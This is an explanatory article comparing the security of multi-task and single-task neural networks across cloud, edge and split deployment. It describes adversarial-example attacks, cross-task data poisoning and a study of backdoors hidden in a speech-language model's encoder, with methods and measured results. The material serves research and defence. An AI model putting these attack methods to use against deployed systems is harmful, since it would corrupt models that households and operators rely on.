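# Security of AI models: single-task versus multi-task learning, and cloud versus edge deployment

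## Tasks, shared encoders and where a model runs

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the result on. The arithmetic depends on values called parameters, and training adjusts them using examples. Attackers can tamper with the training examples, craft misleading inputs, copy the parameters, or measure the machine while it computes. How well these attacks work depends partly on two early design choices. Designers can train one network for several tasks, with layers that the tasks share, or a separate network for each task. They can then run the finished network in a data centre, on the user's device, or partly on each.

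A task is one thing a model learns to predict, such as the depth of each pixel in a photograph. In personalised systems, one user's prediction problem also counts as a task.

### An encoder and its heads

A network can be divided into an encoder and a head. The encoder, which is most of the network, turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation or embedding. The head is a small piece at the end that turns the representation into a prediction. A single-task model has one encoder and one head and shares no parameters with any other model. In a multi-task model, several heads share one encoder. *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), a study of models that analyse program code, calls this arrangement by its usual name, hard parameter sharing, and describes it as the most widely used multi-task strategy in deep learning.

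A doorbell camera might have to detect people, recognise the faces of people the household knows, and read the labels on parcels. Its maker could build three separate models, each with its own encoder and training data, and each processing every video frame from scratch. Or it could build one encoder with three heads. The encoder would process each frame once and pass the same representation to all three heads. The person head would produce a box around the visitor, the face head a name, and the label head a line of text.

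The obvious reason to share an encoder is that the doorbell then stores and runs one large component instead of three. Sharing can also improve accuracy, though not always by much. In *MTL-Split*, Capogrosso, Fraccaroli and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify the size and the type of objects in noisy synthetic images, first separately and then jointly. With MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, joint training raised accuracy on size from 74.85% to 77.23% and left accuracy on type almost unchanged. With VGG16, an older network, accuracy on size rose from 12.5% to 51.1%, mostly because the single-task baseline had failed to learn. There were eight sizes, so random guessing would also score 12.5%.

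### The loss and its gradients

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a multi-task model, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, write the total loss as a weighted sum:

L = Σ λ_c · ℓ(D_c(F(x)), y_c)

Here x is the input, F the shared encoder, D_c the head for task c, y_c the correct answer for that task, and ℓ a loss function suited to it. The weight λ_c sets how much the task counts. The doorbell's loss has three terms, for people, faces and labels. Developers choose the weights in different ways. Mao and colleagues set them all to 1/M for M tasks in their theoretical analysis and adjusted them in their experiments, while the training procedure in *One Model, Many Skills* learns them along with everything else.

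To reduce the loss, training moves each parameter a small step against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Write θ for the encoder's parameters, φ_face for those of the face head, ℓ_c for the loss on task c, and z = F(x) for the representation. The face head's parameters appear in only one of the three terms, so the derivatives of the other two are zero:

∂L/∂φ_face = λ_face · ∂ℓ_face/∂φ_face

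The encoder's parameters are inside F, and F(x) appears in every term. By the chain rule:

∂L/∂θ = Σ λ_c · (∂ℓ_c/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

Every task therefore contributes to each encoder update in proportion to its weight and the size of its gradient. *CMHL* (2026) gives the same calculation for a text classifier with two heads, one for a mental-health condition and one for its severity. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) describes a model with four heads, for age, gender, income and number of children. All four tasks update the shared layers, and each head has only a small set of its own parameters.

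In the doorbell, a mislabelled photograph of a parcel never enters the face head's loss, but it shifts the encoder and so slightly changes the representation the face head receives. The photograph can have this effect without labels for all three tasks. In *One Model, Many Skills*, each example belongs to one task, and a tag routes its representation to the matching head.

This picture assumes that the tasks train together, but in many multi-task systems they do not. Matsubara, Mendula and Levorato (2025), in *A Multi-task Supervised Compression Model for Split Computing*, built a model called Ladon that classifies images, detects objects and labels image regions. They trained its encoder on image classification data alone, froze it, and then attached and trained the heads for the other two tasks. Gradients from those two tasks stop at the heads, so bad detection data could not have altered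 the encoder. Capogrosso and colleagues describe an approach in which developers adding or refining a task either keep the shared layers fixed or update them in much smaller steps than the heads. Whether corruption can spread from one task to another therefore depends as much on the training schedule as on the network's architecture.

### Cloud, device and split

In cloud deployment, the doorbell sends each frame to the provider's servers, which run the whole network and return an alert. In edge deployment, a chip in the doorbell or a machine close to it runs the whole network. In split inference, the doorbell computes the first layers and sends the resulting numbers, called intermediate features, to a server that computes the rest.

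Splitting a network between two machines does not in itself change its answers. As *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) explains, the output of one stage is the complete input of the next, so the second machine can continue where the first stopped. Designers usually compress the features before sending them, which can reduce accuracy. Split inference differs from split learning, in which several machines share the training, and from federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send model updates to a server. Matsubara and colleagues trained Ladon in advance and split only its execution.

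The choice between running a model on the device, running it in the cloud and splitting it between them often depends on which is fastest. *Collaborative Inference for AI-Empowered IoT Devices* (Shlezinger and Bajić, 2022) compares the three for a surveillance camera. On a very slow connection, running the model on the camera is fastest, because uploading anything takes longer than computing on a weak chip. On a fast connection, the cloud is fastest because it has better hardware. Splitting is fastest at a range of speeds in between. Ladon was built for slow links of 100 kilobits per second or less. Its encoder is under one megabyte, at most 2.3% of the combined size of the small single-task models that a device would otherwise need for the three tasks. Matsubara and colleagues measured delays up to 95.4% shorter than with the alternatives, and energy use on the device 65% to 88% lower.

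Where the model is cut also determines how much of it leaves the provider's control. In Chimera, an earlier multi-task design that Matsubara and colleagues discuss, the device had to run at least 34 layers before the features became smaller than the original image.

Doorbells on sale today differ in where they keep face data. Ring stores face profiles in the cloud, not on the device, according to its *Familiar Faces* help page. The page also lists the feature as incompatible with end-to-end encryption, which would prevent Ring from viewing the video. Fox News reports that Amazon, which owns Ring, says it also processes the biometric data in the cloud. According to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, older Nest cameras and doorbells store face data in the cloud, while newer ones keep it in internal memory and use the cloud only for "cleanup". Face data can be stored in one place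 and processed in another, so its storage location does not establish where the recognition network runs.

The table shows who has access to what when the connection is encrypted and neither machine has special protection, such as a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine.

| | Cloud | Device | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
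| Input (the video frame) | Household and provider | Household | Household; the provider receives features instead |
| Intermediate features | Provider | Anyone who can read the device's memory | Provider, and anyone who can read the device's memory |
| Parameters | Provider | Provider, and anyone who can read the device's memory | Provider has all of them; anyone who can read the device's memory gets the first layers |
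| Output (the alert) | Household and provider | Household | Household and provider |
| Hardware that runs the model | Data-centre staff | Household, repairer or thief | Household, repairer or thief for the first layers; data-centre staff for the rest |

Two of these entries need qualifying. Sending features instead of the frame does not guarantee privacy, because, as Shlezinger and Bajić point out, an attacker may be able to work backwards from the features to the original image. And reading a device's memory can be easy or very hard. Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019), in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of access. An attacker may:

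- use only the device's normal interface;
- time its responses or count its network traffic;
- measure its power use or radio emissions from close by;
- probe the wires on its circuit board;
- open the chip itself.

That last level requires a specialised laboratory and often destroys the device. Google describes the internal memory of its newer cameras as neither accessible nor removable. That should stop a curious owner, but it doesn't show whether a well-equipped laboratory could read the memory.

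The table omits the visitor standing in front of the doorbell, who owns none of the equipment but chooses what the camera films in all three placements.

### What attackers know and what they want

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines "white-box" more strictly, so that the attacker also knows the training data. It uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

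Where a model runs largely determines what kind of access an attacker gets. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, class attacks on cloud models as predominantly black-box and attacks on edge models as generally gray-box, because physical access to a device leaks extra information. The difference matters for more than theft, since Isakov and colleagues note that an attacker who holds the model can much more easily find inputs that mislead it.

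Some attacks take place during training. Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, updates or components to change the resulting model. It can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. A doorbell with a backdoor might work correctly for months and then announce a stranger as a family member because of a particular badge on his coat. The attacker needs to influence both the training and what the camera later films.

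Other attacks do not change the model. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a mistake, such as a parcel label with faint printed noise that makes the doorbell misread the address. Model extraction is copying a model's parameters, structure or behaviour without permission, by collecting its answers to many queries or by reading the model from a device. Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in the training data, such as whether a particular person's photographs were used to train the face recogniser.

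A side channel is information that leaks through the way a computation runs, such as its timing, power use or traffic. If the doorbell uploads video only when it detects a person, anyone who can measure its wireless traffic can tell when visitors arrive, no matter how good the encryption is.

### Where the two choices meet

In principle, the choice between single-task and multi-task learning is independent of where the model runs. The loss function does not depend on the machine, and a network with any number of heads can be split between layers. The doorbell's maker can combine either three separate models or one shared encoder with any of the three placements, and all six designs would work.

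Designers tend to share an encoder between tasks on small devices, because memory is scarce and one encoder takes less of it than three. *MTL-Split* puts the shared encoder on the device and the heads on a server. Capogrosso and colleagues explain that each head is small, but with enough tasks the heads together become larger than the encoder.

An attacker who buys a doorbell built this way and reads its memory gets the first part of the model for all three tasks. The heads stay on the server, so the attacker has white-box access up to the cut and black-box access after it. With separate models, the maker could have chosen where to run each task, for instance running person detection on the doorbell and keeping face recognition entirely in the cloud. A single shared encoder removes that choice unless the maker adds a second copy. Running the encoder in the cloud does not guarantee its secrecy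 either, since a developer may start from a public one. Matsubara and colleagues, for example, have published Ladon's trained models for anyone to download.

Sharing an encoder also changes what the server receives. If the doorbell had a separate model for parcel labels, the maker could train that model's encoder to discard faces, and the uploaded features would reveal little about who is at the door. A shared encoder has to keep the information the face head uses, so even when the household only wants a parcel label read, the server receives features that the face head could use to identify the person holding the parcel.

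## Adversarial inputs against single-task and multi-task models

A network that learns several tasks from the same images might be harder to fool, because the attacker has to disrupt several outputs with one change to the input. It might also be easier to fool, because a change that disrupts the shared encoder can affect every task. Researchers have published evidence for both views since 2020. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing attacks on all tasks with attacks on one task. For example, an attacker might want a doorbell camera to get the person, the name and the parcel label wrong together, or might care only about the name.

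Most of the experiments give the attacker white-box access, which a thief might gain by extracting the model from a stolen device. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the parameters, and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in many small steps, and after each one it adjusts the image to keep the total change within a fixed budget ε. Two common measures of that change are the L∞ and L2 norms. An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the others barely move.

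### Why averaged gradients cancel

Mao and colleagues argued that more tasks make a model harder to fool, and they derived a rate. Write r_c for the gradient of task c's loss with respect to the image. An attacker who targets M equally weighted tasks follows the average of their gradients:

R = (1/M) · Σ r_c

For a small change δ to the image, the total loss rises by about R · δ. Under an L2 budget the largest possible rise is ε‖R‖, so the expected length of R serves as a measure of vulnerability. Now assume that every task's gradient has mean zero and the same expected squared length σ². Expanding the square gives:

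E‖R‖² = (1/M²) · [ Σ E‖r_i‖² + 2 · Σ_{j<i} E(r_i · r_j) ]

If the tasks are independent, the second sum is zero and σ²/M remains. Vulnerability then falls as 1/√M. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the M(M − 1)/2 pairs each contribute ρσ², and the result is:

E‖R‖² = σ² · [1 + (M − 1)ρ] / M

With four tasks and uncorrelated gradients, the bracketed term is 1 and vulnerability is √(1/4), or half the single-task value. If every pair of gradients has a correlation of 0.5, vulnerability is √(2.5/4), or about 0.79 of the single-task value. Adding more tasks at that correlation lowers vulnerability only a little further, because it cannot fall below √0.5, or about 0.71.

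This derivation covers only attacks on all tasks at once. An attacker who targets one task follows r_c alone, so no gradients cancel. The derivation also doesn't depend on the shared encoder, because the gradients of four separate models given the same photograph average out in the same way. Sharing an encoder matters only if it changes the gradients, and it could easily make them more alike, which would weaken the cancellation.

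### The 2020 measurements

To check the theory, Mao and colleagues first used a segmentation model, which assigns a class such as "road" to every pixel, and treated each output pixel as a task. The gradient's length fell as they included more pixels, quickly at first and then more slowly as the chosen pixels lay closer together and became more correlated. On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor photographs labelled for many tasks, the length also fell as they added whole tasks, except when they added depth. Depth values have no upper limit, and the researchers suspected this produced larger losses and therefore larger gradients.

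They then attacked all tasks at once on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They scored segmentation by the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. The attack cut the single-task model's score from 44.77 to 15.75. A model that had also learned depth and image reconstruction fell from 45.82 to 16.36. Both models lost about 29 points, and the extra tasks raised the score under attack by about 0.6. They helped depth more, lowering its error under attack from 6.81 with one task to 5.81 with three. The largest gains they report for attacks on all tasks are 7 points in segmentation and a 60% lower error on other tasks.

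They also found gains when the attacker targeted only one task, which their theorem does not predict. On Cityscapes, they trained a main task alongside an auxiliary task with a small weight. Under their strongest attack on segmentation, the best two-task model scored 6.24 and the single-task model scored 5.04. An auxiliary task also lowered the depth error under the strongest attack by 11%.

In the broadest test, Mao and colleagues paired each of 11 Taskonomy tasks with each of the other ten, making 110 two-task models, and attacked only the main task with an L∞ budget of 4 brightness levels. In 90 of the 110 models, the main task did better under attack than in the single-task baseline, and the average improvement was about 10%. One kind of depth estimation improved by 59% when trained with segmentation, while another got 17% worse when trained with reshading, a task about how light falls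 on surfaces. The researchers tried two weights for the auxiliary task and kept whichever gave the more robust model, which somewhat inflates the count of 90 because the single-task baselines had no such choice.

### The 2022 reply

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the work with 935 models built from combinations of the same 11 tasks. They confirmed the earlier result under L2 attacks. Under L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, however, extra tasks did not reliably help, whether the attacker targeted one task or all. Extra tasks also did not reliably help at any budget above 4/255, the budget Mao and colleagues had used for their 110 pairs. Larger encoders did worse. With ResNet50 and ResNet152, two sizes of a standard image network, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the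 attacker targeted one task.

The study measures the relative rise in a task's error, so a value of 2 means the attack tripled the error. The table shows results for five tasks on the small ResNet18 encoder, with each task trained both alone and together with one of the other four. Auto-PGD is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the attack.

| Task attacked | PGD, trained alone | PGD, trained with one other task | Auto-PGD, trained alone | Auto-PGD, trained with one other task |
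|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Depth along the camera axis | 5.61 | 5.28 to 6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50 to 24.98 |
| Straight-line depth | 6.40 | 5.93 to 8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08 to 26.00 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43 to 9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99 to 17.76 |
| Occlusion edges | 22.57 | 12.93 to 19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4 to 171.8 |

Ghamizi and colleagues write that, under L∞ attacks, no single-task model was more vulnerable than the multi-task models with the same main task. Their own results contradict this. Under PGD, 11 of the 20 task pairs were less vulnerable than the main task alone, and both surface normals and occlusion edges (the outlines where one object hides another) were less vulnerable with every partner task. The table supports only the weaker claim that adding a second task does not reliably reduce vulnerability.

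In the last row, every partner task appeared to protect occlusion edges against PGD but made them more vulnerable to Auto-PGD, so a designer who tested only with PGD would have chosen the wrong design.

### Marginal vulnerability

The assumption that all tasks have gradients of the same size is a more likely explanation for the failure than the choice of norm, which probably does not explain it by itself. Averaging shrinks the gradient at each pixel, so the cancellation should also roughly hold under L∞ budgets.

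Ghamizi and colleagues define marginal vulnerability as the change in a model's vulnerability when the attacker adds one more task to the N already under attack. With equal weights, they show that:

marginal vulnerability ≤ ε · ( E‖r_{N+1}‖ + max_{i≤N} E‖r_i‖ )

The limit depends on the sensitivity of the new task and of the most sensitive existing task, but not on the number of tasks. It is only an upper limit, so it does not refute the 1/√M rule. When the gradients are independent and equal in size, the marginal vulnerability is negative, as the 2020 theorem implies.

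Suppose a robust task has a gradient of length 1, a sensitive task has a gradient of length 10, and the two gradients are uncorrelated. Their average has length √(1 + 100)/2, or about 5. A model trained on both tasks is therefore about half as vulnerable as one trained only on the sensitive task, but about five times as vulnerable as one trained only on the robust task. In the experiments, segmentation was the sensitive task. The researchers trained models on five tasks and added the tasks to the attack one at a time, and most of the increase in vulnerability came when they added segmentation.

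Giving sensitive tasks less weight during training worked well against PGD but not against two adaptive attacks. For a model trained on depth and segmentation, the new weights cut the relative rise in depth error under PGD from 5.74 to 1.25. Under Auto-PGD, the rise was 17.17 without the new weights and 18.27 with them. A second adaptive attack, which rescales each task's gradient at every step, also cancelled the benefit. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the apparent protection to gradient masking, meaning that the defence made the gradient a poorer guide for PGD but did not remove the adversarial examples.

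### When one gradient dominates

In the example with gradients of length 1 and 10, the average points almost exactly along the longer one, so an attacker who follows it will badly damage one task and hardly affect the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this gradient dominance in practice in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), using NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks (segmentation, depth and surface normals). Attacking the sum of the three losses damaged the tasks in much the same pattern as attacking segmentation alone. Some of the robustness that earlier studies measured against attacks on all tasks may therefore have come from a poorly aimed attack.

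Their alternative, the dynamic gradient balancing attack (DGBA), divides each task's gradient by that task's current loss before adding them up:

Σ (1/ℓ_i) · ∂ℓ_i/∂x

The attacker then maximises the sum of the tasks' relative increases in loss. Measuring depth in millimetres instead of metres multiplies both the loss and its gradient by a thousand, leaving their ratio unchanged, so the choice of units can no longer make one task dominate. DGBA can replace the usual gradient in any gradient-based attack.

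Zhang and colleagues measure damage as the average relative loss of performance across tasks, which can exceed 100% because an error can more than double. On a fully shared NYUv2 model with a budget of 8 brightness levels, Auto-PGD did 67.42% damage when it followed the summed loss and 108.57% with DGBA. Attacking depth alone did 133.54% damage. That attack had little effect on the other two tasks but increased depth error enough to pull up the average, so a high average does not mean that every task has failed.

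### How damage spreads through shared layers

The same experiments tested how sharing parameters between tasks affects the damage from attacks, using models that ranged from three independent networks to one fully shared encoder. On NYUv2, DGBA with Auto-PGD did 87.58% damage to the independent networks and 108.57% to the fully shared model. However, damage did not rise steadily with sharing. Of the eight models in the main comparison, the one that suffered the most damage, 122.50%, shared so little that it had 96% as many parameters as the three independent networks.

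The results on how attacks transfer between tasks are more consistent. Zhang and colleagues attacked one task and divided the average damage to the other tasks by the damage to the attacked task. For an attack on segmentation, this ratio was 0.02 with no shared layers, rose with each additional block of layers the tasks shared, and reached 0.46 with full sharing. The ratio rose from 0.17 to 0.53 for an attack on surface normals, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 for an attack on depth.

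They conclude from these results that sharing parameters makes multi-task models less robust in general, but their own results on Tiny-Taskonomy, a smaller version of Taskonomy for which they used five tasks, do not support this. The same attack did 270.25% damage to independent networks and only 192.85% to the fully shared model. The six partly shared models also suffered less damage than the independent networks. Sharing still spread damage in some cases. An attack on surface normals alone did an average of 23.21% damage across the five tasks with independent networks and 76.06% with full sharing. The evidence that attacks spread from one task to another through shared layers is therefore fairly good, but the effect of sharing on total damage depends on the dataset and the tasks.

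Training separate networks does not fully isolate the tasks either. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) tested 11 separate models on driving images. Six drew boxes around objects, and five outlined each object with a mask. No two models shared parameters, but several used the same type of encoder. The researchers scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, and used a perturbation budget of 16/255, larger than in most of the earlier tests.

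Noise designed for a detector with a ResNet50 encoder cut that detector's score from 30.2 to 0.18. The same images cut the score of an outlining model with a ResNet50 encoder from 19.8 to 1.5, although it was a different network trained for a different task. A detector with the same overall design but a Swin transformer encoder fell less, from 31.8 to 17.0. The type of encoder mattered more than the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that giving each task a different encoder may be safer than sharing one.

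Adversarial images that transfer between models also help attackers who cannot inspect the model they want to fool. Zhang and colleagues crafted images on their fully shared NYUv2 model and tested them on models they treated as black boxes. Images made with DGBA and Auto-PGD did 84.44% damage to the original model, up to 43.78% to partly shared models and 25.32% to independent networks. A doorbell maker might keep face recognition in the cloud to protect it. If the cloud model has the same type of encoder as the person detector on the doorbell, an attacker could use the detector to prepare images that also mislead the face recogniser.

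### Attacking a task that the attacker cannot see

A shared encoder can make a task vulnerable to attack even when the attacker has neither the task's head nor any labelled examples for it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024) imagine an entrance camera that openly identifies people and secretly estimates their age and gender. The attacker has white-box access to the encoder, perhaps because the developer used a public encoder unchanged, and can use the heads of the visible tasks.

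The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose one skill when it trains only on others. The attacker copies the encoder B and trains the copy further on the visible tasks alone. The result, B′, no longer extracts some of the information that the hidden task needs. The attacker then looks for a small change δ to the image that makes the original encoder produce the forgetful copy's representation:

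minimise ‖B(x + δ) − B′(x)‖

The hidden head receives a representation that lacks the information it needs, while the visible heads still get what they need. A stronger version pushes the representation further in the same direction and adds a penalty for mistakes on the visible tasks.

Zhe and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, using five yes-or-no attributes and hiding one at a time. When they hid "smiling", the stronger attack cut its accuracy from 92.11% to 30.59%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on the visible attributes was 99.82%, higher than on clean images, probably in part because the penalty rewards correct answers on those tasks. The simpler version was unreliable. It lowered accuracy on "wearing lipstick" only from 93.02% to 88.26%, while the stronger one lowered it to 38.57%. The stronger attack still worked when the attacker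 could see only the outputs of the visible heads, but it did less damage on four of the five attributes.

Stealthy attacks of this kind do not require a hidden task. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a way to damage one chosen task while sparing the rest, and tests it on NYUv2 and Cityscapes. On NYUv2, this was generally less effective against the chosen task than a plain attack, but the advantage for the attacker is that the system still seems to work. If a doorbell detects a visitor and reads the parcel label correctly, its owner has little reason to doubt the name in the alert.

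### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. Mao and colleagues combined it with multi-task learning on the Cityscapes dataset. Under the strongest attack on segmentation, adversarial training raised a single-task model's score from 5.04 to 17.05, and training the model to estimate depth as well raised it to 19.45. Adding a second task also reduced the error in depth estimates under attack by 8.4%.

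Adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. In the same experiments, it lowered the single-task segmentation score on these images from 48.58 to 41.95, and adding a depth task raised it only to 43.27.

Zhang and colleagues trained multi-task models on NYUv2 to withstand attacks on every task. Training on DGBA examples reduced the damage from DGBA, here built on PGD, from 88.51% to 16.64%. Training on examples made from the plain sum of the losses reduced it to 16.62%, so the DGBA examples gave no advantage. Average accuracy on clean images dropped by 14% to 17%, depending on the attack used in training.

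The results also show an advantage of sharing layers between tasks. Training one model only on adversarial examples aimed at segmentation also reduced the damage from attacks on depth from 105.74% to 16.70%, and from attacks on surface normals from 53.36% to 6.60%. The shared layers that carry an attack from one task to another appear to carry the protection as well. A developer with three separate networks would have to run adversarial training three times.

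### Choosing auxiliary tasks

After reweighting failed, Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that adding tasks reliably improves robustness only when the added tasks are not very vulnerable themselves. They say that for every single-task model, at least one two-task model was more robust under adaptive attacks. In the table above, this holds under Auto-PGD for four tasks but not for occlusion edges, where every added task made the model less robust. For segmentation, the best added task changed the result only from 0.89 to 0.88.

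Testing every combination takes a lot of computation, so they looked for shortcuts. The vulnerability of a pair of tasks on the small ResNet18 predicted its vulnerability on ResNet50, with a correlation of 0.94. Performance on clean images predicted robustness even better, at 0.98. Results from models trained for only 50 of the 150 rounds were less predictive, at 0.55. These shortcuts can help rule out bad combinations early, but a developer would still need to test the final choice with an adaptive attack, because the result for occlusion edges reversed.

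### Checking tasks against each other

A system with several outputs can also look for contradictions between them. If a car's object detector reports a lorry where the outlining model finds an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. Chen and colleagues built a detector of attacks on this idea. A box and a mask agree when they overlap by at least half and have the same label. The consistency score combines the share of boxes that have a matching mask with the share of masks that have a matching box, and it simplifies to:

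C = 2 × matches / (boxes + masks)

With 10 boxes, 8 masks and 6 matches, C is 12/18, or 0.67. If an attack makes the detector report 40 boxes and only 2 match a mask, C falls to 4/48, or 0.08. The system raises an alarm when C drops below a threshold. A threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms on clean images, and a threshold of 0.2 would miss attacks.

The researchers tested all 30 pairings of their six detectors and five outlining models. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. It was above 85% for every pair, above 95% for most, and 99.9% for the best. They also tested a physical patch designed to make a model miss traffic signs, which the check detected in real time.

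Pairs with the same type of encoder did surprisingly well, given how easily attacks transferred between them, because the two models failed in different ways. Noise designed for one detector made it report many riders and motorcycles that were not there, while the outlining model reported far fewer of them. Their consistency scores fell as low as zero.

In these tests the attacker optimised the noise for one model at a time and did not try to make the two outputs agree. An attacker who knew about the check could look for noise that makes both models report the same false objects. Reweighting also looked strong until Ghamizi and colleagues tried attacks designed to get around it, so the 99.9% detection rate may not hold against an informed attacker.

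The check also requires tasks whose outputs overlap. Boxes and masks describe the same objects, so they can contradict each other. The outputs of the doorbell's person detector and face recogniser overlap much less. A box around a visitor is consistent with any name, so the check would not detect an attack that changes only the name.

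## Poisoning that spreads from one task to another

An attacker who relies on adversarial examples has to alter every image they want the model to get wrong. Poisoning changes the model itself, and the damage lasts until someone retrains or replaces it. In a multi-task model, the attacker may not need access to the data for the task they want to harm. For example, if a doorbell maker trains one model to recognise both faces and parcels, poisoned parcel photographs from customers may make the model worse at recognising faces, even if the maker guards its face photographs carefully.

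### Reaching a task through related tasks

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2018) was the first study of this problem. In the systems it examines, each task has its own linear model, with no shared encoder. Training estimates how closely the tasks are related and pulls the weights of related tasks towards each other. Personalised services such as spam filters and recommendation systems use this kind of learning, with each user as a task.

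Training minimises this loss:

Σ_i (1/n_i) · Σ_j ℓ(w_i · x_ij, y_ij) + (λ₁/2) · tr(WWᵀ) + (λ₂/2) · tr(WΩ⁻¹Wᵀ)

The first term is the average error on each task's n_i examples. W has one column of weights, w_i, for each task, and the second term keeps these weights small. The matrix Ω has a row and a column for each task, and its off-diagonal entries are positive for similar tasks and zero for unrelated ones. The third term penalises weights that don't fit these relationships. Training fits both W and Ω, under the constraint that the diagonal of Ω adds up to 1.

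The study distinguishes three attacks. In a direct attack, the attacker adds bad examples to the task they want to harm, for instance by posting fake reviews of a product. In an indirect attack, the attacker cannot reach that task's data, so they add bad examples to other tasks instead. For example, someone who wants to spoil another customer's recommendations could open fake accounts and submit carefully chosen ratings from them. A hybrid attack combines the two.

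Finding the most harmful examples is an optimisation problem with two levels, because every change to the injected examples leads to a different trained model:

maximise Σ_{i in targets} L(D_i, w_i*), where W* is the result of training on the clean and injected data

Here D_i is the genuine data of target task i, and the attacker controls only the injected examples. The researchers' algorithm, PATOM, trains the model, calculates how a small change to each injected example would affect the target tasks' loss, changes the examples to increase that loss, and trains the model again. It keeps the examples on the same scale as the genuine data. In the researchers' tests, it converged in fewer than ten rounds.

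To see how an example in one task can affect another, hold Ω fixed and solve for the weights at the end of training. With a squared-error loss, the weights of task p are:

w_p = Σ_i Φ_ip · Σ_j α_ij x_ij, where Φ = Ω(λ₁Ω + λ₂I)⁻¹

The inner sum covers genuine and injected examples. The multiplier α_ij is larger for examples that the model fits badly. Each task's weights are therefore a combination of the training examples of every task, and Φ_ip determines how much task i's examples contribute to task p's weights.

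For two tasks with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 and an Ω with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it, Φ has about 2.82 on the diagonal and 1.91 off it. If the multipliers stay fixed, a poisoned example in task 2 has about 68% (1.91/2.82) as much weight in task 1 as in task 2. If the off-diagonal entries of Ω are 0, so are those of Φ, and the example has no weight in task 1.

The experiments fit this pattern. In a dataset from a robot arm with seven joints, each task was to predict the torque at one joint. Direct attacks with 30% injected data raised the error by about 50%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each task was to recognise one digit, and indirect attacks had almost no effect. Those tasks are only weakly related, so poisoning spreads very little between them. Closer relationships between tasks make multi-task learning useful, but they also make indirect poisoning easier.

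In practice Ω changes during training, because the model learns it from the poisoned data. Zhao, An and colleagues found that the tasks receiving poisoned examples became strongly correlated with each other. A defender could look for groups of strongly correlated tasks, although honest users with similar tastes would also produce them.

These attacks assume the attacker knows everything about the model, but a real attacker usually knows less. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, studied the same kind of threat in federated multi-task learning.

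### A poisoned encoder in a clean system

In a deep network, the obvious way for poisoning to spread from one task to another is through the shared encoder, which many developers download from someone else. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when only part of a system is poisoned. In the speech model it uses, an audio encoder turns a recording into a representation, a small connector converts that into a form a language model can use, and the language model reports the words and the speaker's emotion, gender and age.

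The researchers attacked one task at a time. They added a typewriter sound to 5–7.5% of the training recordings and changed the labels, for example to "angry". When all three components trained on this data, the sound produced the attacker's chosen answer in 99.2% of transcription tests and 93.7% of emotion tests. The model still worked normally on clean recordings.

They then tested the components separately in two ways. First, they trained one component on poisoned data, with the other two taken from a clean model and frozen. Second, they froze one component from the fully poisoned model and trained the other two on clean data. The second test resembles a case where a developer downloads a poisoned component and builds on it. The table gives the share of recordings containing the trigger that produced the attacker's answer.

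| Poisoned component | Transcription, others frozen clean | Emotion, others frozen clean | Transcription, others trained clean | Emotion, others trained clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Language model | 0% | 57.1% | 0% | 17.2% |

With six emotions, random guessing would produce "angry" about 17% of the time. Only the emotion backdoor in the encoder clearly survived clean training of the other components. Backdoors for gender and age failed in this test.

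To find out why, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between representations of the same recordings with and without the trigger. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. At the output of the poisoned encoder, it was 0.62 for transcription and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks. After the connector had trained on clean data, the similarity rose to almost 1 for transcription, gender and age, but only to 0.93 for emotion.

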